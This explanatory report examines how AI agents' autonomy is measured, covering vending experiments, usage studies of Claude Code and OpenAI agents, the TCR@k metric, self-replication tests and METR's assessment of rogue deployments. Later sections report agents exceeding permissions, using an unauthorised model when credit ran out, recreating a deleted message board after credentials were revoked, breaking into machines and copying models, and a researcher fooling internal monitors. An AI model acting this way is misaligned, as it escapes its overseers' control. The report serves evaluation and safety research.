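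People helped with both projects. Viewers could write to the agents in the group chat during these early months, and some offered advice or practical help. A human volunteer hosted the event in the park, since someone had to be there. The amount of money raised and the number of guests therefore reflect both the agents' work and the help they received. To separate the two, the organisers would need to count each time a person stepped in and judge whether the agents could have continued without that help.

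### What people supplied

All four tests look more independent from the outside than they do in a list of what people provided:

| | Project Vend | Vending-Bench 2 | Remote Labor Index | AI Village, first projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Make a profit | End the year with the most money | Satisfy a client's brief | Raise money, then hold an event |
| **Money** | A starting balance | $500, simulated | Up to $50 or $150 of computing per project in 2026 | Sage paid for the models and computers |
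| **Accounts and tools** | Slack, checkout system, notes, web search | Simulated email and search, notes, reminders | A computer with professional software | Computers, internet access, group chat |
| **Legal identity** | Human organisers stood behind the shop | None needed | None needed, as a freelancer had already done the paid job | The charity received the donations |
| **Work by people** | Restocking, sourcing goods, checking purchases | None during a run | Writing the brief, collecting files, judging the result | Advice from viewers, hosting the event |
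| **Restarts and repairs** | Staff corrected errors and rewrote instructions | Each run starts afresh | A critic agent asks for revisions | Sage chose when the agents worked and what came next |

The organisers set the goal in every test, and none of the agents had to obtain its own computer or pay the company that runs the model. In the second phase of Project Vend, the organisers gave Claudius no means of payment so that it would check with a person before every purchase. Andon Labs' other real machines worked similarly. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions for seven machines in companies' offices but could ask Andon Labs, for a fee, to help with orders and physical work.

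Some of this help is little evidence of what the agents can do, because a human shopkeeper also receives deliveries from other people, and a new employee does not usually buy her own computer. Help matters more when people replace the agent's judgement, as they did by stopping the onion contract. A profit figure does not distinguish between these kinds of help.

A shop's reported profit can leave out the cost of human help. Suppose an agent's shop makes $300 in a month, but staff spend ten hours getting the agent out of trouble. At $40 an hour, their help costs $400, so the shop lost $100. A simulation avoids this problem because nobody helps during a run, but it leaves out many situations where a real shop would need help.

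Profit and completion scores therefore measure what an agent can do with a given set of tools and support. They do not measure how much autonomy it has been granted, since two agents could each earn $1,000 even if one bought stock freely and the other needed a person to approve every order. The scores also cannot show whether an agent pursues goals independently, because an agent that follows its instructions well will try to make money whether or not it would do so without them. Even a large profit would not show that an agent could pay its own running costs, because someone else still controls the bank account and the computer.

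Final outcomes also reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, as *AutoVend* notes. The paper describes newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions. For a real shop, the most useful addition would be a record of every human intervention, with an estimate of what the agent would have lost without it. Staff could make that estimate more reliable by leaving some cheap mistakes uncorrected. For example, they might let Claudius sell a metal cube at a loss and see whether it notices the missing money and raises the price.

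## How much human help agents receive in real use

Companies that make agents can count human interventions in ordinary use because their software logs each approval, message and interruption. Anthropic published a study of such logs in February 2026, drawing on two sources. The first is its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next, so it sees individual tool calls rather than whole tasks. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

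Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations. Claude read and categorized them instead, and the researchers checked its work against internal data where they could. Several of the study's main figures therefore depend on Claude's judgement of what other copies of Claude were doing.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In this study, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

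Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so the growth occurred in a very small share of use. Anthropic suggests that the arrival of new users, who tend to give Claude less freedom, may have kept the typical figures flat.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious projects. This is a reasonable reading, but growth driven by better models could also look gradual, because people take time to discover what a new model can do and the published curve is a seven-day average.

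After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Claude presumably did not become less capable then, so turn length depends on who is using the agent and for what.

The length of a turn also depends on how fast the model works. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on generating text, it would take 18 minutes in this mode, but the agent would do the same amount of work unsupervised. Splitting a job among several agents that work at once has the same effect.

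### Why auto-approval and interruptions both rise

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manually approving any action (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, but they interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise. Users who approve every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt, but once they switch approvals off, they have to watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong. For example, a programmer might let Claude edit twenty files without asking, then stop it when she sees it starting to rewrite a part of the program she wanted left alone.

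The two averages fit this account but do not prove it, because the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users might approve everything and look away while others watch closely, and the averages would look the same. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted the tool to act more independently from the start. Part of the rise may also come from the default settings. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and users who disliked this changed it as they learned how. Now that auto mode is the default, the auto-approval rate is a much weaker measure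 of what users choose.

In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. People therefore check individual actions least often on complex tasks, where an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

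Claude also stops by itself, and in Claude Code it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
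| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops show a limit on the model's abilities. A missing password limits Claude's access, and Claude may ask for approval only because of the permissions the user has given it. When Claude offered a choice of approaches, it may have been unsure, or the choice may have been the user's to make. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Some stops may come from the product's planning mode.

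### Scoring a million tool calls

For the API, the researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

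Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user who had asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Among the published examples, the group with the highest average risk was attempts to hide, inside ordinary-looking software, code that steals access keys. This group scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.

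The researchers did not define each score from 1 to 10 and relied on Claude's general judgement instead. They advise using the scores only to compare actions. Claude also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic believes many of the attempted thefts were security tests. It does not know whether anyone carried out the cryptocurrency trades that agents ordered, which had an average risk score of 2.2.

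80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These percentages correspond to about 270,000 calls with no visible human involvement and about 8,000 that could not be undone. The published figures do not include the number of calls in both groups, which would be the most useful number for judging the danger.

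The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but that it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. One cause was human-written text that the agent was only processing, such as a message it was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The estimates can also miss involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

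Counting tool calls also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are for users. Suppose an agent handles each complaint by making 124 harmless research calls and then emailing the customer. Only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every task ends in an irreversible action. The same method gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, though not necessarily half of the agents or tasks.

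### Could models handle more than people give them?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites the smooth growth in turn length and METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take humans nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, and the typical turn was far shorter.

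As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's measure of how long tasks take people is not directly comparable with how long an agent runs. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish almost five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the longest turns may already include tasks near the model's limit. Short turns are not good evidence of unused ability either, because the user may only have wanted one line of code fixed.

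The gap also shrinks at 80% reliability, where METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 falls to 49 minutes of human work.

Anthropic's data on its own staff are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent managed with less help, but this doesn't establish an overhang, which would mean that staff were still helping more than they needed to. A model that had simply improved would produce the same two trends. A company could test for an overhang by withholding help at random in low-stakes sessions and seeing whether the results get worse.

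Since that study, many people have given agents larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the share of users who had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes rose to 80.6% between December 2025 and May 2026. The share for requests that would take more than an hour rose to 70.2%. One such request is enough for a user to be counted, so these figures don't measure how often people delegate long tasks or whether the agent succeeds.

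OpenAI's own workers use agents much more heavily. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), a summary of the company's usage data, reports that only 10.7% of them run a single workflow at a time and 28.6% regularly oversee five or more agents. In June 2026, the median worker's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, they ran for 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

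Nobody can follow 71 hours of agent work in a day, so the heaviest users' agents may already have more freedom than a person can supervise. The Next Web objects that OpenAI's employees may not represent other users, because their company sells the product, and that no outsider has verified the numbers. Running time also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish unaided

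OpenAI has since published more directly relevant estimates of coding agents' success on tasks its research staff gave them. The first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include much of the work that is hardest to check.

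A second report followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". It estimates how often agents completed tasks with no human intervention at all, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
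|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in the first group and nearly tripled in the second, but agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks. These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate, not all research at OpenAI.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher could reasonably give an agent much more freedom when monitoring runs than when writing that code.

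Such differences also make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Suppose they delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% of the total to 60%. The overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents:

0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%

0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 25% ≈ 57%

The rise in this example is almost as large as the one OpenAI found for tasks of two to four hours. The example assumes an extreme shift in the mix of tasks, so such a shift probably does not account for the whole increase OpenAI found. Researchers may also have learned which tasks of each kind an agent is likely to finish, which would raise the rate further. Repeating a fixed set of old requests with each new model would separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation.

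Agent work per researcher has kept growing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. In interviews, staff still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The September report had found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people were still choosing the direction of the research.

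Experiments with open-ended research support this division of labour. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of computing credits to answer them. The agents had plenty of freedom but could not yet do the work. Two papers are a small sample, but success rates for well-defined requests can easily miss this type of task.

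Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) rates how far Claude has taken over the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously; "led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

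To build this index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because Anthropic's figure is the share of all measured work that Claude does mostly alone, while OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks. A company could score high on one and low on the other if its staff delegated nearly everything and then had to step in to fix most of it.

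People at Anthropic directly check very little of what these agents do. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and human reviewers see about 50 of them. Another system checks actions before they run. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but software now does most of the routine monitoring.

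The evidence since February therefore supports the overhang claim for some tasks but not others. Agents that monitor training runs could probably do more alone. On tasks that agents finish unaided a quarter of the time, people seem to step in because the agents need help.

### Counting completions by the help they needed

A single success rate cannot show whether an agent works alone or depends on frequent rescue. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose reporting a series of rates instead. Their measure is TCR@*k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* human interventions per task:

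TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no help. TCR@∞ is the share it completes when any amount of help is allowed, and is closest to the score on an ordinary benchmark that doesn't count how often the agent would have to ask for approval.

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks, and the agent finishes 55 with no help, 70 with at most one intervention and 80 with unlimited help. Then TCR@0 is 55%, TCR@1 is 70% and TCR@∞ is 80%. The 25-percentage-point gap between TCR@0 and TCR@∞ comes from the 25 tasks that the agent finished only with human help, of which 15 took one intervention and 10 took two or more. The other 20 tasks failed even with unlimited help.

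Of the 80 successes, 31% involved human help. An advertised success rate of 80% would be correct, but it would include the tasks completed with help. A customer who planned to leave the agent alone overnight should expect a rate closer to 55%.

The gap doesn't show how much help those 25 tasks took in total. If the 10 harder ones needed two interventions each, the total is 35. If they needed 12 each, it is 135, and the gap is still 25 points. Kolluri and colleagues therefore also add up the interventions on all successful tasks and call the total the human-in-the-loop load. But an agent that fails a difficult task adds nothing to this load, so it can appear to need less supervision because it succeeds less often.

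Neither measure accounts for how much work an intervention takes. A person would spend two and a half minutes in total on the 15 tasks with a single intervention if each needed a ten-second click to approve a payment, but five hours if each needed 20 minutes of correcting the agent's plan. TCR@0, TCR@1, TCR@∞ and the load would be the same in both cases.

Kolluri and colleagues designed their agent, Prudentia, so that it can replace many narrow approvals with one broad one. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out ten jobs listed in an email. Because an outsider could have planted instructions in the email, a cautious system asks the user to approve each one. Prudentia can ask the user once to vouch for the email, and then does all ten jobs without asking again. The task then counts towards TCR@1 instead of only TCR@10.

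This saves the user nine interruptions but makes the remaining one much more important. If she overlooks a malicious instruction in the ninth item, she won't get another chance to catch it before the agent acts. Ten separate prompts might not protect her either if she stops reading them. Which arrangement is safer depends on how carefully she reads the email, and the intervention count does not measure that.

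The paper's results show that permission rules can change TCR@0 without any change in the model. The researchers tested agents on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks with no intervention. Prudentia completed 59.1% with the same model. Prudentia labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, plans around those labels, and asks for approval only when an action would break a security rule. Most of its advantage came from needing permission less often.

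No real people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the actions that would have required approval and assumed that a person would have granted it whenever the task succeeded. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out users who refuse a sensible request, answer late or give wrong information. The approvals also guard only against planted instructions, so an agent that misreads a harmless email can follow every rule and complete nothing useful without ever asking for help.

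TCR@*k* is also harder to interpret when applied to records of real use. The experiment used fixed rules to determine when the agent needed a person, but in ordinary use people decide for themselves, and they sometimes step in when the agent would have managed without them. In the example above, some of the 25 assisted tasks might have succeeded without help, so the 55% could underestimate the agent's capability. It could also be an overestimate if users accepted faulty work among the 55 without noticing.

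The gap would be more informative if the company recorded the reason for each intervention. Suppose that 10 of the 25 assisted tasks stalled only because the agent lacked a password, and that in the other 15 a person corrected a mistake. Giving the agent its own account could raise unaided completions from 55 to 65 with no change in the model, but the agent would have wider access. The remaining 15 would need a better agent, or a person who keeps checking its work.

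## Whether an agent could keep itself running without its operators

An agent that finishes a task with no human intervention still depends on people to keep running. Somebody rents the computer that runs its harness, a company operates the model, and a customer pays for both. If the customer closes their account, the agent stops. An agent would be operationally independent only if it could keep running after its operators tried to stop it or stopped paying.

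### What an agent would have to supply for itself

The agent would need a model, either its own copy of the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) or paid access to a copy on someone else's servers. It would also need computers, money to pay for them, and some way to survive attempts to shut it down. If any of this depended on the operator's account, the operator could still cut the agent off.

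A browser and a command line give an agent only part of what it needs to keep running without its operators. It can visit a cloud provider's website with the browser and install software on a machine it controls with the command line, so it might be able to move its harness to another computer. But an agent built on Claude or GPT would still have to send every request to servers that run that model, through an account that the company providing the model can close.

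To run without the company that operates it, an agent would need its model weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, both companies required two people to approve any access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

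The case is different for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An agent built on one needs no account with the developer, and no company can withdraw the model or filter the agent's requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so they may soon gain skills that only closed models have now.

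An open-weight agent still has to pay for a computer or take one over. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a graphics processor that can run a fairly small open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $8,800 to $17,500 a year. The best average profit in Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business, is about $15,000 a year. That would cover the rent at the lower end of the range, but the model that earned it, GPT-6 Astra, is closed and would be too large for this processor and too expensive for this budget.

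Results outside simulations are worse. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, but an agent that had to pay for its own server might not have much longer.

| Need | Agent on a closed model | Agent on an open-weight model |
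|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Must keep using the company's servers, or obtain private weights | Can download a copy |
| **Computing power** | An ordinary computer for the harness | A powerful graphics processor as well |
| **Money** | Pays for each use of the model | Pays for the processor |
| **Accounts others can close** | The model company's and the cloud provider's | The cloud provider's |
| **Shutdown** | The model company can cut off every copy | Someone has to find and stop each copy |

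### Testing the parts separately

Releasing an agent and trying to catch it would be a dangerous test, so evaluators began by testing the abilities it would need separately. The main example is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power and the money for it, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping that copy running. One task requires an agent to pass financial companies' identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

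Air and colleagues report that the best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is much more generous than an ordinary success rate. If an agent succeeds in only 7% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is already above one half:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

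This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but a poor way to predict how a real attempt would go, because a cloud provider that has rejected nine suspicious applications may not consider a tenth.

The institute later tracked 11 of the tasks over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy of a model and keep it running.

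The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to carry out several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It also had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. These results are more than a year old, and the agents of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

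Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so replication results no longer determine whether OpenAI can release a model.

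### Testing the whole chain

RepliBench scored its tasks separately, and nobody ran them as a single sequence. In 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade Research, ran their own sequence. They told an agent on one computer to break into a second, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. Nobody helped the agent during a run, and the harness approved every command automatically.

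The open-weight models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. Even when Claude fully succeeded, it left behind a working Qwen agent and still depended on Anthropic's servers to run.

| Agent's model | Took full control of the second computer | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
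| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 left a working copy in 33% of runs, and its two predecessors never did. All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which is right for measuring capability but makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate is only 7% when refusals are counted as failures. Its safety training offers limited protection because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

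The results for Qwen3.5-122B illustrate why success on the parts need not mean success on the whole. The researchers divided the work into nine stages. Among runs that reached a given stage, the model completed it between 50% and 100% of the time, and the average across the nine was 85%. A component test might well have reported that average. But a run had to get through all nine, and of 47 runs, 30 took control of the second computer and 9 of those produced a working copy:

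30/47 × 9/30 = 9/47 ≈ 19%

An agent can do well at most stages of a task and still usually fail because of one. Claude Opus 4.5 broke into the second computer every time and copied the model in 86% of runs, but most of the copies it started never answered a request. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had largely overcome this problem, and the success rate rose from 16% to 81%. Overall success can rise very suddenly when a single weak stage improves, a change that an average of the stage scores would barely have shown.

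An agent may do worse in a full run than multiplying its success rates on the separate steps would suggest, because a component test usually starts it afresh, with the correct output of the previous step already in place. In a full run, the agent has to build on its own untidy work, and it may have used up much of the text it can process before it reaches the hard part. Air and colleagues found that runs which failed late typically ran out of this space or of time. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which an older and smaller Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when the researchers gave it direct access to the second computer. In the 30 runs where Qwen3.5-122B had taken control of the second computer by itself, it produced a working copy 30% of the time. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

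Component scores can also understate an agent's ability, because an agent in a full run can sometimes avoid a step it would have failed. In the Palisade tests, some agents downloaded the public copy of the Qwen model instead of transferring the one they had, although nobody had suggested it.

The researchers next tested whether a copy could repeat the process against a new computer. Starting from copies saved from earlier runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second computer and 6% at the third. Single attempts at each of the three computers would therefore all succeed about once in a thousand times. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed three copies in a row, across rented machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

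These were easy targets. Each computer had one deliberate weakness, had none of the defences a company would normally add, and stored its login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which computer to attack and made sure the machine had suitable graphics processors. Few machines reachable from the internet have those, and Air and colleagues think finding a vulnerable one is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

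The experiment also left out half of the requirements for independence. The agents took computing power without paying, so they needed no income, and nobody tried to find the copies or shut them down. A copy is hard to overlook because the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and keeps expensive processors busy, though that kind of traffic is routine at companies that work with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the tests, so 81% is probably too low for the best agents on these targets, but it doesn't show how they would do against defended ones.

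### Hidden agents inside AI companies

An agent already working inside an AI company would need far less to keep itself running, because the model and the processors are already there, the company pays the bills, and employees start new computing jobs all day. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would not be operationally independent, since the company could still switch off the machines, but it would first have to know that the agents existed.

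METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the company on which private facts METR could publish, and then wrote the public report. It assessed whole companies because a model that is harmless in one company's systems might be able to exploit a weakness in another's.

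METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

Agents could finish software projects that take people days or weeks when progress was easy to check along the way. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A METR researcher wrote 32 plans for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of them good and half bad, and Anthropic's best internal models performed close to chance at telling which were which. With only 32 plans, it would be hard to distinguish guessing from 60% accuracy. But the agents also made obvious mistakes in practice, such as giving incoherent justifications.

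**Motive.** METR pointed to agents' habit of cheating or exceeding their permissions on hard tasks, sometimes deceptively, but knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. 80,000 Hours considers limits on computing power the most likely reason for a rogue deployment in 2026, because an agent about to run out could improve its chances of success by taking more. In its example, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular OpenAI model for a task, but found that the account had no credit left and used a free model from elsewhere on the internet.

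80,000 Hours describes extra computing power as one of the agents' "own independent goals". The evidence does not support that wording, because an agent that takes more computing power to finish its task is still pursuing an aim that somebody gave it. The distinction may matter little to a company's security staff at first, since the unauthorised agents would be running either way. But it affects how long they would run, because an agent with no aim beyond its task has no obvious reason to continue once the task is done.

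**Opportunity.** Employees often let agents use their permissions, including the right to start jobs on the company's machines, and the systems that monitor agents may not cover some of those jobs. To test the monitoring, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this harder, because the monitors can usually read its reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read his notes.

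According to 80,000 Hours, Rein thought that a hostile Claude could get away with any single action but would have to take many to achieve much, and that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks. This was Rein's own judgement, and it covered only Anthropic. METR had no researcher inside the other three companies, so it knew much less about how well their monitoring would withstand an attack.

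METR judged that the companies' agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but could not make them highly robust. At Anthropic, a small deployment might have had enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. Agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a priority. 80,000 Hours drops the word "plausibly" from its summary, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is. METR did not report that any rogue deployment had taken place.

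The assessment ended on 16 March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Some later evidence points that way. In August, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had been using an internal system as a shared message board. The company deleted the board, rebuilt the system and revoked the agents' credentials, but the agents recreated the board by another method and resumed working together. This is a kind of persistence, although the agents restored a means of communication rather than surviving an attempt to shut them down.

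Stealth seems to have improved less. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (October 2026) wrote that agents still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the year's incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This evidence excludes any incidents that reviewers did not find.

### What the companies could withhold

METR took part in the pilot on terms that let any company withdraw, for any reason and without public notice, until that company had approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

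The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR promised to mention this only where it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it withheld unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the risk, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

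The companies had no right to approve the public report, however, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Under these terms, the report is more likely to omit something embarrassing than to be wrong in its main conclusion. METR stands by that conclusion, which does not flatter the companies.

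METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its reviews from that autumn are narrower. Each covers one section of a single Anthropic risk report, and the terms varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact that data, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers of the pilot had to rely on METR's judgement about which redactions to mention.

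Participation is still largely voluntary. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the pilot, objects that no US federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of these risks. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, noted that the heads of leading AI companies had committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. GovAI wants those assessments to run continuously and cover the monitoring, permissions and alignment of internal agents, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The Palisade results are an argument for such frequent assessment and reporting, since the Claude model that left a working copy in 16% of runs was followed only three months later by one that did so in 81%.

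## Measuring whether an agent pursues goals, given or its own

In the replication tests, agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to, so the results show what agents can do but not what they are inclined to do. Tests of inclination measure whether an agent uses its full ability for the goal people gave it, whether it keeps that goal over a long run, and whether it ever acts for a goal that nobody gave it. An agent may do one of these things without the others. For example, an agent that works diligently on its assigned goal may have no goals of its own.

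### Using full ability for a given goal

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by measuring goal-directedness, which they define as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They compare the agent's result with the result its skills predict, after subtracting from both what random actions would achieve:

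goal-directedness = (achieved − random) / (predicted − random)

Suppose random play earns 10 points, an agent's separately measured skills predict 90, and the agent achieves 70:

(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75

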